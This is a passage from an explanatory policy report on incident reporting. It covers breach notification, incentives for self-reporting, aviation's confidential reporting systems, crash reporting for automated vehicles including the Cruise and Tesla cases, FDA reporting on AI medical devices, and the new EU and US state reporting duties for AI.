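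The benefit is modest, partly because breaches cause only some identity theft. In the study, breaches accounted for at most 35% of cases with a known cause, so reducing those cases by 6.1% lowers the total by about 2%. The true effect could be larger, because a breach notice may prompt people to check their accounts, discover a theft and complain to the FTC, which would raise the number of reported thefts.

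The laws also differ in ways that an average doesn't show. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* notes that some states require companies to notify regulators as well as consumers, and that the laws vary in enforcement and in how likely harm must be before notice is required. A notice that arrives six months after a breach, or is the tenth in a year, is unlikely to help much. Notices still have a value that crime statistics don't measure, because people have a reasonable claim to know that a company has lost their data even if nobody misuses it.

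### How public should the reports be?

Publicity disciplines companies by letting customers leave and victims sue, but this also gives companies a reason not to admit a breach. *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* (Pape, 2026) reports that in June 2026 banking groups were trying to get the SEC's disclosure rule scrapped while asking Congress to keep a law on confidential threat-sharing. Banks have an obvious interest in keeping their failures private, but their willingness to share threats in confidence suggests that they object more to public disclosure than to reporting itself.

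Deadlines for public disclosure can even help attackers. In November 2023 the ransomware group AlphV complained to the SEC that MeridianLink, a software company it said it had hacked, had not disclosed the attack. The four-day rule had not yet taken effect, but the group evidently saw the threat of exposure as a way to pressure a victim.

CIRCIA will shield companies' reports from public-records requests and from use as evidence in enforcement actions. The protection does not cover the underlying incident or answers that CISA has to obtain by subpoena, as a security executive told Poireault. A company therefore has a reason to report before CISA asks. But a confidential report to CISA doesn't warn patients whose records are for sale.

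Under the GDPR, the data protection authority gets early, confidential notice of a breach, and the organisation tells the people affected directly if the risk to them is high. The organisation must also record every breach, including those it decides not to report, so that the authority can check those decisions later. This arrangement seems a better compromise than the SEC's rule, which leaves both the timing and the threshold largely to the company and then makes it tell everyone at the same time.

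### What the Uber conviction adds

The company pays the fines and settlements for hiding a breach, even though one executive may have made the decision to hide it. In November 2016, hackers told Uber they had copied its data, including records of about 57 million passengers and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber's security after an earlier breach, and its security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to the agency ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant to reward researchers who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. New management disclosed the breach a year later.

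In 2018 Uber paid $148 million to settle with the states over its failure to notify people. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge imposed three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

Personal liability changes the incentives of a manager who would otherwise leave the shareholders to pay. But Sullivan's conviction covers much less than a general failure to report. The obstruction charge depended on an investigation already under way, and the jury did not convict him of missing a state's notification deadline. His case is very different from that of an executive who honestly but wrongly judges a breach immaterial and hides nothing from investigators.

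The threat of prosecution therefore works best at deterring executives from deceiving an agency or paying hackers to lie, because they know what they are hiding. It could do harm if security staff feared prosecution for honest mistakes, because they might then investigate less or write less down.

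## Which protections make people report their own failures?

A person or company that discovers its own mistake can report it, or keep quiet and hope that nobody finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when reporting is the better choice. In their model, an offender who comes forward pays a sanction r. If the offender stays silent, the authority finds out with probability p and imposes a larger sanction s. Reporting makes sense only if

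r ≤ p × s

The comparison also works if r and s include lawsuits and lost customers as well as fines. Suppose a company would lose $10 million if the authority discovered a failure it had hidden, and the chance of discovery is 10%. Hiding the failure then costs the company $1 million on average, so it will report only if reporting costs less than that. If audits raise the chance of discovery to 40%, reporting is worthwhile if it costs less than $4 million.

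Suppose that reporting would in fact cost the company $3 million. An authority could get it to report in several ways:

| Change | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence | Does the company report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3m | $1m | No |
| Confidentiality and immunity | $0.8m | $1m | Yes |
| Audits raise the chance of discovery to 40% | $3m | $4m | Yes |
| A penalty for concealment raises the loss on discovery to $35m | $3m | $3.5m | Yes |
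| Employees have a 40% chance of telling the authority | $3m | $4.6m | Yes |

In the last row, the company avoids discovery only if its employees stay quiet (a 60% chance) and the authority doesn't find out some other way (a 90% chance). The chance of both is 54%, so the chance of discovery is 46%. A law that protects whistleblowers can therefore lead a company to report even if no employee uses it.

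Some US laws already punish concealment separately from the violation being concealed. Under one that Kaplow and Shavell mention, a company that fails to report a release of hazardous substances can be fined, and individuals can be imprisoned, apart from any penalty for the release. The inspections that led Italian banks to file more reports probably also worked by making it riskier not to report.

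Threats are less effective at getting people to report near misses. An audit may find little evidence of a near miss, and if the chance of discovery is only 1%, someone who would lose $10 million if caught loses $100,000 on average by staying silent. People must therefore lose almost nothing by reporting, which is why near-miss systems need such strong protections.

By the same formula, a company with a 10% chance of being discovered needs a discount of at least 90% on the penalty to come forward, and one with a 40% chance needs at least 60%. Kaplow and Shavell observed that actual discounts were often modest even when the chance of punishment was well below 100%, and thought this might explain some of the silence. Other offenders stay silent because they underestimate the risk or don't know that they have broken a rule. Protection can't prompt a report from people who don't know, like the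 hospital staff who mistook harm for a normal complication.

### Five kinds of protection

Suppose a mechanic realises after a flight that they fitted the wrong part, and reports it. Five different promises could protect them:

| Protection | What it prevents | What the mechanic still has to fear |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy from the public | Journalists and passengers reading the report | A penalty from the regulator, which knows everything |
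| De-identification | Readers learning who was involved | Recognition by colleagues who know about the incident |
| Immunity from penalty | A fine or the loss of a licence | Dismissal, or a lawsuit |
| Exclusion from lawsuits | Use of the report as evidence in court | A lawsuit that relies on other evidence |
| Protection of the employee | Dismissal or discipline by the airline | A penalty from the regulator |

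A protection does little to encourage reporting if it doesn't cover what the reporter fears most. A mechanic who mainly fears losing their job gains little from a promise that the regulator won't fine them, and an airline that mainly fears lawsuits gains little from protections for its mechanics. Aviation has tried most of these protections, in different combinations.

### What NASA offers US pilots

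In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction, descended too early on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, according to NASA's aviation safety newsletter *CALLBACK* (2026). That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

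The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of this crash. The FAA asked NASA to run it because it recognised that its own enforcement role would put people off, as AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts. (AOPA is an association of US pilots.)

Each aviation safety report form sent to NASA has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. NASA stamps the strip with the time, returns it to the reporter and keeps no copy, according to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). It also deletes other details that could reveal who was involved, so it has no name to give to the FAA, a court or a newspaper. But NASA passes reports about accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached.

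The FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, but it can still act on what it learns elsewhere, for example from a controller who saw a plane at the wrong altitude. It may then formally find that the pilot broke a rule. The pilot can use the stamped strip to avoid a fine or a suspended licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it involved no crime or accident and did not reveal a lack of qualification or competence
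- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- the pilot reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Since the finding still stands, a pilot who avoids a penalty this way may have to wait five years before the waiver can help them again. The waiver covers only FAA penalties, so an airline can still discipline the pilot and a passenger can still sue. It also covers only the person who filed. Gilbert (2007) explained in *NASA clarifies its aviation safety reporting system* that some captains had written that they were also reporting on behalf of their first officer, which did not protect the first officer. NASA prefers separate reports because two accounts of an incident give a fuller picture.

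Filling in a form takes little effort and can protect a pilot's licence, and AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file to get the waiver. This incentive is strongest when somebody else may have noticed the mistake. If nobody did, the FAA will probably never find out, and the waiver is almost useless. Pilots who report unnoticed mistakes must have other reasons, such as wanting to warn others, and confidentiality lets them do so with little risk.

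NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to the *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. NASA has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts since 1976, about one for every 280 reports. It also credits the reports with contributing to rules such as the 1981 ban on non-essential cockpit activity during critical phases of flight.

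People use the system, but we can't tell from these numbers how much of that is due to the immunity. US air traffic controllers provide a rough before-and-after comparison. *AeroSafety World* (2007), an aviation safety magazine, reported that a safety official at the controllers' union said the FAA's air traffic organisation practised "a blame and punishment culture", while the FAA called its safety culture very strong. The FAA then introduced a separate non-punitive programme for controllers. Rosenkrans (2012) reported that controllers filed far more reports under this programme than before, and that NASA officials found the reports more candid and detailed.

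### Denmark before and after 2001

People may report fewer incidents when their reports are no longer confidential. In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the aviation authority to disclose incident reports. Airlines and other operators complained, and by 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors. Danish pilots had no guarantee against prosecution before or after 1997, so the loss of confidentiality is the most likely cause of the fall. Dekker and Laursen (2007), in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting*, write that reporting to other confidential systems also dropped sharply or stopped when contributors faced exposure through the courts.

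The Danish parliament unanimously changed the law, and a new flight safety reporting system began in August 2001. The law made reporting compulsory, with a fine for failing to report, and made it a crime to reveal who had reported. People who report within 72 hours are immune from punishment unless the event involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse, according to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024). Employers can still retrain air traffic controllers whose skills have slipped, or take them off duty.

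The Danish system also makes silence riskier. A near-collision usually involves at least one controller and two crews, all of whom must report it. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is protected only if the controller has reported it too. A controller who stays silent therefore has to trust several strangers to break the law by not reporting it either.

The best-documented figures come from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control company, whose head of incident investigation contributed to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004). In the first year of the new reporting system, controllers reported 40 to 50 losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. That was roughly three times the 15 reported the year before. Total reports rose much more, from 15 to 980, because controllers also began reporting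 technical faults and small deviations from procedure.

The government's figures are consistent with this. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) counts 3,617 reports from the whole industry in 2002, of which roughly 870 (about 24%) concerned air traffic control. Reports of problems in flight rose by more than 75%. The increase lasted, and by early 2007 the authority was still receiving an average of about 3,700 reports a year.

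Most of the increase in reported losses of separation probably came from greater willingness to report, since dangerous encounters between aircraft are unlikely to have suddenly tripled. But the legal duty, the secrecy and the immunity arrived together, along with a briefing campaign and a new investigation department at Naviair, so we can't tell from the Danish figures how much each contributed.

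Some evidence suggests that the reports made flying safer. They revealed many cases in which aircraft had nearly entered a runway without permission, and the authority launched a safety campaign in autumn 2002. Reported runway incursions by private pilots rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The campaign may have caused the initial rise by teaching pilots to recognise incursions. The later fall could plausibly reflect a real improvement, because the authority traced most of the problem to one airport with a complicated layout, but it could also mean that private pilots had lost interest in reporting.

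### Just culture in European law

Other European countries were slower to protect people who reported incidents. According to Moxon, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, warned that unwarranted prosecutions led to a "don't get caught" culture. FlightGlobal later reported that European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. A Eurocontrol official attributed the lack of progress in those two areas to the lack of legal protection in most countries.

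The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) combines a duty to report with such protection. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and several other groups must report within 72 hours any event that may pose a significant risk to safety, normally to their employer. The employer then has another 72 hours to tell the authority. Doctors in Canadian hospitals, unlike these groups, have no legal duty to report.

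In return, the regulation provides for a "just culture", in which people aren't punished for decisions in keeping with their training and experience, but can be for gross negligence or deliberate violations. Neither governments nor employers may use the reports to assign blame or liability. The protection also covers colleagues mentioned in a report, but a colleague who was required to report the same event and deliberately didn't can lose it. The UK's version of the rules, *Article 16 Protection of the information source*, also requires each organisation to consult staff representatives before writing its own just culture rules.

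The protection is incomplete because national criminal law can still allow prosecutions and victims can still bring civil lawsuits. Countries may bar the use of reports as evidence in those cases, but they don't have to.

The regulation's effect on reporting is also difficult to measure. Belgian controllers now file ten times as many reports per 100,000 aircraft movements as in 2010, according to *Safety culture*, published by skeyes, the country's air traffic control company. Their reports rose by 62% between 2015 and 2016, but skeyes attributes part of this increase to the regulation's longer list of reportable events. Denmark's total had risen for the same reason.

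Whether people report their own failures depends heavily on where their organisation draws the line between an honest mistake and misconduct. In his foreword to the *Roadmap*, the psychologist James Reason objected to "no-blame" cultures because they failed to confront people who knowingly and repeatedly took dangerous risks. He estimated that organisations that had drawn this line judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events to be culpable. If so, staff could report the great majority of unsafe acts without fear.

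New Zealand's aviation authority tried to act only against recklessness, but the law still punished carelessness, and the authority believed that this made many people hesitate to report. Alaska Airlines promised not to discipline most employees who reported errors, except for a series of errors that showed a general lack of care. It counted two or more errors as a series, so an employee who had reported one would have good reason not to report the next.

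### Objections to secrecy and immunity

Secrecy can leave victims uninformed. This is less of a problem in aviation because the strongest protections cover events that hurt nobody. NASA's confidentiality and Denmark's immunity don't apply to accidents, and a passenger whose plane came too close to another usually has no loss to recover. But a patient whose medical records have been stolen needs to know. A regulator can keep a company's account of the causes confidential and still require the company to tell the people affected, much as the GDPR does.

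The public also has an interest in knowing how safe an industry is. The EU regulation requires each country to publish an annual safety review with anonymised figures, so a traveller can learn which kinds of incident are common but not which airline has the most incidents.

Another objection is that immunity can shelter negligence. Excluding gross negligence from immunity solves only part of the problem, because ordinary carelessness still goes unpunished. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, letting offenders report without penalty removes the deterrent altogether, since they can always report and pay nothing. Their solution is to charge those who come forward slightly less than the expected penalty for silence. The company with a 10% chance of losing $10 million would pay just under $1 million and would have about as much reason to prevent the failure as before.

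Pilots need such a charge less because a crash would endanger them too. A company may save money by taking fewer precautions while its customers bear the harm, so giving it full immunity is riskier. Reducing the fine is often better, but this works only if the fine is the main cost of reporting. If lawsuits alone would cost the company $3 million, even waiving the fine would not make it report, and the authority would have to increase the chance of discovering unreported failures instead.

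It is also doubtful that pilots' trust in NASA would carry over to competing companies. Pilots risk their own licences and gain nothing from another pilot's embarrassment, but a company may worry that a rival will recognise it in a de-identified report and use the report to win customers. Competing companies can still share information about failures. Banks pool their loss records through ORX, organisations can send NASA copies of their internal safety reports, and Naviair meets the major Danish airlines twice a year to discuss safety problems. These arrangements are mostly confidential, and they let members learn from failures any of them could have.

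Protection for a company can also conflict with protection for its employees. According to Angelucci and Han, schemes for companies that report their own crimes often shield the employees involved as well, while schemes for employees who report are rare. An employee who was involved in the wrongdoing may therefore be protected if the company confesses, but would have no guarantee of protection if the company stays silent and the employee goes to the authorities alone.

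Employees are often a better source than outsiders because they are much closer to the evidence of unsafe products, according to the European Union's whistleblower directive (2019). Many of them seem to stay silent. In a 2017 European Commission consultation, 85% of respondents believed that workers rarely or very rarely report threats to the public, because they fear the legal and financial consequences. This is only the opinion of people who chose to respond, but it fits the fears that injured factory workers and Danish controllers described. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends whistleblower protection for AI as well.

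A regulator can offer a company and its employees different terms. It could promise an engineer who reports an honest mistake full immunity and protection from dismissal, while offering the company only a reduced fine for reporting the same failure promptly. The company would then have to decide quickly whether to report, because any engineer who knew about the failure could safely report it first.

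## What happened where AI products already fell under a reporting duty?

Two kinds of AI product were subject to mandatory reporting before any legislature wrote a reporting law for AI. Since 2021, carmakers in the US have had to report crashes involving automated driving. Medical device makers have had to report malfunctions for decades, and some of their devices now use AI. Both duties fall mainly on the manufacturer. A carmaker can often detect a crash from data the car transmits, but the maker of a diagnostic program may never learn that the program missed a tumour.

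### Which crashes carmakers must report

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued its Standing General Order in June 2021. The order went to 108 companies, according to FreightWaves' *Daimler, Navistar, Volvo ordered to report autonomous truck crashes*. It binds only the companies it names, which include carmakers, software suppliers and robotaxi operators. Dealers and private owners have no duty to report.

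The order treats two kinds of system differently. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human driver must pay attention throughout. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least under some conditions. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, sets these triggers:

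| Result of the crash | Level 2 | Automated driving | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report | Report | 5 days |
| An air bag deploys | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | Report | 5 days |
| Property damage above $1,000, and some smaller damage | No report | Report | 15th of the next month |

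A crash counts if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the impact until the crash was over. The window has to be this long because a driver who sees danger may take back control just before the collision. Tesla's own safety statistics include a crash only if the system was on in the last five seconds before impact, according to a letter from two senators to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). If a driver takes back control eight seconds before hitting a wall, the crash can be reportable to NHTSA but missing from Tesla's figures.

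The deadline runs from when the company has notice of the crash, even if it hasn't verified the information. Notice can come from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit. A carmaker therefore can't postpone the deadline by taking weeks to decide whether a crash matters, as a listed company can after a cyberattack. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, companies must update a report when they receive new information, but they don't have to look for it.

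The 2025 amendment extended the reporting deadline for some crashes from one day to five. It also ended duplicate reports of the same crash and monthly reports from companies with nothing to report. These changes reduce paperwork with little downside. The other main change dropped the tow-away trigger for Level 2 systems, which Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised. If a car on driver assistance hits a barrier and has to be towed, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, the company no longer has to report the crash to NHTSA.

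The current order runs for three years from April 2025. NHTSA has announced plans to propose a rule that would make the order permanent, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements*. In May 2026 the agency was still seeking approval to collect the reports for another three years.

### Why the counts cannot rank carmakers

By September 2026, Tesla had reported nearly 4,000 crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the industry's total (Lambert, 2026, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*). That implies an industry total of roughly 4,700. These counts don't show that Tesla's system is the most dangerous, because NHTSA does not collect mileage and Lambert believes Tesla's cars drive more miles on driver assistance than any other maker's.

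Carmakers also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. Some cars transmit crash data almost immediately. Others record little, and their makers may hear of a crash only if the owner complains and mentions that driver assistance was on. An invented comparison shows how far this can distort the counts:

| | Maker A | Maker B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven on driver assistance | 1 billion | 200 million |
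| Reportable crashes | 500 | 200 |
| Crashes per million miles | 0.5 | 1 |
| Share the maker learns about | 90% | 15% |
| Reports filed | 450 | 30 |

Maker A files 15 times as many reports, although its cars crash half as often per mile. If the public read the counts as a ranking, a carmaker could improve its position by installing sensors that detect fewer crashes. The senators want NHTSA to require carmakers to report mileage and fleet size, which would correct for differences in how far the cars drive but not in how many crashes their sensors detect.

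Incident counts for robotaxis and driver-assistance systems can't be compared, because companies have to report minor damage only for robotaxis. Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had at least 14 reported incidents after their launch in June 2025, according to Electrek, and some may have been scrapes that Tesla would not have had to report for a car with Level 2 driver assistance. The 2025 amendment also makes it harder to compare one year with another.

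Automatic crash data can miss some of the most severe crashes, although incident data usually skews towards severe events. A violent crash can destroy the equipment that transmits the data, and the senators' letter cites reports that this happened in several fatal Tesla crashes. The company must then learn of the crash from the police, the family or the news.

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the version of the driving system, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Lambert found that Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. NHTSA still sees the full reports and can investigate, but outsiders can't tell whether two crashes had the same cause or whether a software update fixed the problem. NHTSA's chief counsel can reject a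 confidentiality claim, and the senators asked why the agency lets Tesla withhold so much.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

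Cruise's initial reports to NHTSA described the collision but omitted that the robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian, the part of the event most clearly caused by its software. Anyone reading the reports would have concluded that a human driver had caused the accident and that the robotaxi had stopped. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to correct the software.

The day after the crash, Cruise employees also played a video of it to regulators. They relied on the video to show what happened and did not mention the dragging. A poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. The department received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the full video at their first meeting.

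Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. It blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and did not find that employees had set out to deceive them. Whether or not the deception was deliberate, better detection would not have helped, because Cruise had detected the failure within hours and its staff had passed the information on internally. The information was lost only when the company chose what to write in its report to the authority.

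NHTSA settled with Cruise for $1.5 million and required the company to produce a plan for complying with the reporting rules, according to Teslarati's *Cruise ordered to pay $1.5 million over crash response*. California's utilities regulator imposed a further penalty of $112,500. In a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, Cruise also admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid $500,000. The total, about $2.1 million, is far less than the $70 million that Fiat Chrysler's US company agreed to pay in 2015 for failing to report deaths, injuries and other data, according to NHTSA's *Civil Penalty Settlements*.

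Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more than the fine did. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise also had other problems, including high costs, so the concealment doesn't fully explain these events. But a robotaxi company that misleads the authority issuing its permit risks losing that permit, which would do much more harm than a fine of this size.

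### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's reporting after finding numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes. Most were covered by versions of the order that required a report within one or five days of the company receiving notice of the crash. Tesla had filed many of the late reports in a single batch. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla said that a data collection problem had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

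NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), an October letter to Tesla, lists more than 100 potentially late reports. The agency asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash, which systems had failed, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed. It also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. NHTSA knew of that crash from an article in *The Independent*, which said Tesla blamed a drunk driver.

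Whether Tesla broke the order may depend on what counts as notice. Suppose a car transmits crash data in January but, because of a software fault, the staff who file reports don't see it until August. A report filed in August is seven months late if Tesla had notice when its servers received the data, but on time if notice requires an employee to see it. The order's definition favours the first reading because it covers information received in any form, including reports from vehicles. The second reading would also reward a company for neglecting its own data.

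The order allows penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, so a report 200 days late could in theory cost about $5.6 million. The maximum for a related series of violations is about $139 million, which 25 such reports would reach.

Tesla's answers were due on 21 November 2025. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), written that day, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its response confidential permanently. It argued that competitors could copy its technology and its methods of investigating incidents, and that hostile readers could use the material to smear its brand. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or penalty in the inquiry.

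A separate NHTSA investigation has since added to the doubts about Tesla's reporting. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) examines crashes in which glare or dust had impaired the cameras. Tesla told the investigators that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. Tesla had far better crash data than most carmakers, but seems to have had trouble turning it into reports.

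### Medical devices and the MAUDE database

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report within 30 days any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The duty therefore covers some near misses, which the car order does not. Manufacturers must report within five working days when they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

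Hospitals have to report device-related deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, within ten working days. They may report malfunctions but don't have to. So if an AI program misreads a scan and a radiologist corrects the error in time, the manufacturer has a duty to report only if somebody at the hospital volunteers the information.

The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined MAUDE reports on AI devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023. It linked 823 devices to 943 reports. Nearly all the reports concerned fewer than five products, including a blood glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes.

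The average of just over one report per device is misleading because most devices had none. Some of those may have worked well or had few users, but it is hard to believe that hundreds of diagnostic programs made no dangerous errors in years of use. MAUDE can't be used to tell a safe device from one whose errors nobody noticed or reported.

Many of the reports that do exist contain little information about the AI. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports on AI devices. They judged that 108 (25%) might concern the AI, and that 148 (34%) lacked the detail needed to tell. A complaint about a glucose monitor, for example, could stem from a faulty test strip, a weak battery or the software. Babic and colleagues also found that missing data was a serious problem in the reports they examined.

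Even a failure that involves the AI may begin outside the software. Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 266 safety events involving devices with machine learning in *More than algorithms* and found that most involved problems with the data going into the device. For example, software that is working as designed can give a wrong answer when an image is taken at a bad angle. To prevent similar errors, a manufacturer would need to know about the image as well as the answer.

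### Why a wrong prediction rarely becomes a report

A nurse can see when an infusion pump stops, but a wrong AI prediction looks just like a right one until somebody finds out the correct answer, which may take a year for a missed cancer. By then the manufacturer may have updated the software, and the radiologist may not remember what it showed.

The definition of a malfunction adds to the difficulty. Under the FDA's rules, a device malfunctions if it fails to meet its performance specifications or otherwise doesn't perform as intended. A program labeled as detecting 90% of lung cancers will miss 100 out of 1,000 even when it performs as intended, so the manufacturer can argue that a single missed cancer is not a malfunction. The duty to report deaths and serious injuries may still apply, but only if somebody suspects that the software contributed.

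The table shows two failures that individual reports would be unlikely to reveal:

| | Cancers | Detected | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance as promised | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 100 |
| After hospitals install new scanners | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 200 |
| Performance as promised, larger patient group | 900 | 828 (92%) | 72 |
| Performance as promised, smaller patient group | 100 | 72 (72%) | 28 |

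After the change of scanners, the program's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, so it misses 200 cancers among a thousand patients instead of 100. Each additional error looks like the 100 that doctors already expected, and the errors may be spread over dozens of hospitals. The FDA's form has codes for software problems and incorrect results, but each report describes a single event, and the fall in accuracy is visible only across many patients' results.

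In the last two rows, the program meets its 90% target overall but misses 28% of cancers in the smaller group and 8% in the larger one. Recording the patient's age, sex and race on every report would not be enough to expose this, because a database of failures leaves out the successful detections needed to calculate the rates. An analyst would see 72 missed cancers in the larger group and 28 in the smaller, and might conclude that the larger group was worse off.

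### What the reports added to press coverage

A local newspaper that covers a fatal crash usually can't find out whether driver assistance was on. The carmaker often can, and the Standing General Order requires it to tell NHTSA. Lambert has matched Tesla's redacted reports to deaths that the press had covered as ordinary accidents by comparing the city, the model and the time of the crash. *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a Tesla turning left killed a teacher in Batavia, and that Tesla's data showed driver assistance was on. This gives investigators a reason to ask whether the software caused the crash, but doesn't prove that it did.

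The reports have also led to investigations. In October 2024, four crashes reported under the order led NHTSA to open its inquiry into poor visibility, which initially covered about 2.4 million cars. One of the four killed Johna Story in Arizona in November 2023, the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*. Tesla reported the crash seven months later, on 27 June 2024. The next day, it began developing an update to the software that detects when a camera can't see properly. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes NHTSA had identified by March 2026.

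The order contributed less to an investigation of Teslas that may have broken traffic laws. NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under the order and four media reports. One likely reason is that running a red light without hitting anything is not a reportable crash.

The senators' letter lists other events that the order leaves out, such as near misses with children, driving past a stopped school bus, and blocking emergency vehicles. It cites news coverage from April 2026 in which officials said that five Waymo robotaxis had blocked first responders during a shooting. NHTSA can still investigate such events, but it has to rely on witnesses and journalists to learn about them.

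Incident reports are unlikely to show when medical software fails to raise an alert, but outside researchers have found such failures. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested software that hundreds of US hospitals were using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared the software's alerts with patient records at one university's hospitals and found that it had missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The FDA had not reviewed the software as a medical device.

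## What do AI reporting laws require today?

US rules on cars and medical devices apply to AI only because it is part of a product that regulators already oversaw. Legislators have since written reporting duties for AI itself. Most of these duties apply to AI labs and cover only serious harm.

Outside China, two of these duties apply in practice in December 2026: the EU's duty for the most capable general-purpose models and California's. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. The EU also has a duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it will apply to few companies before December 2027.

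| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Public? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No | Set by each country; €15m or 3% of turnover where the AI Office enforces |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities too | No | €15m or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
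| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or similar for the 24-hour notice | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
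| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

The three states define a frontier developer as a company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also has annual revenue above $500 million.

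### The four harms in the EU definition

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms, which DLA Piper (2025) lists:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

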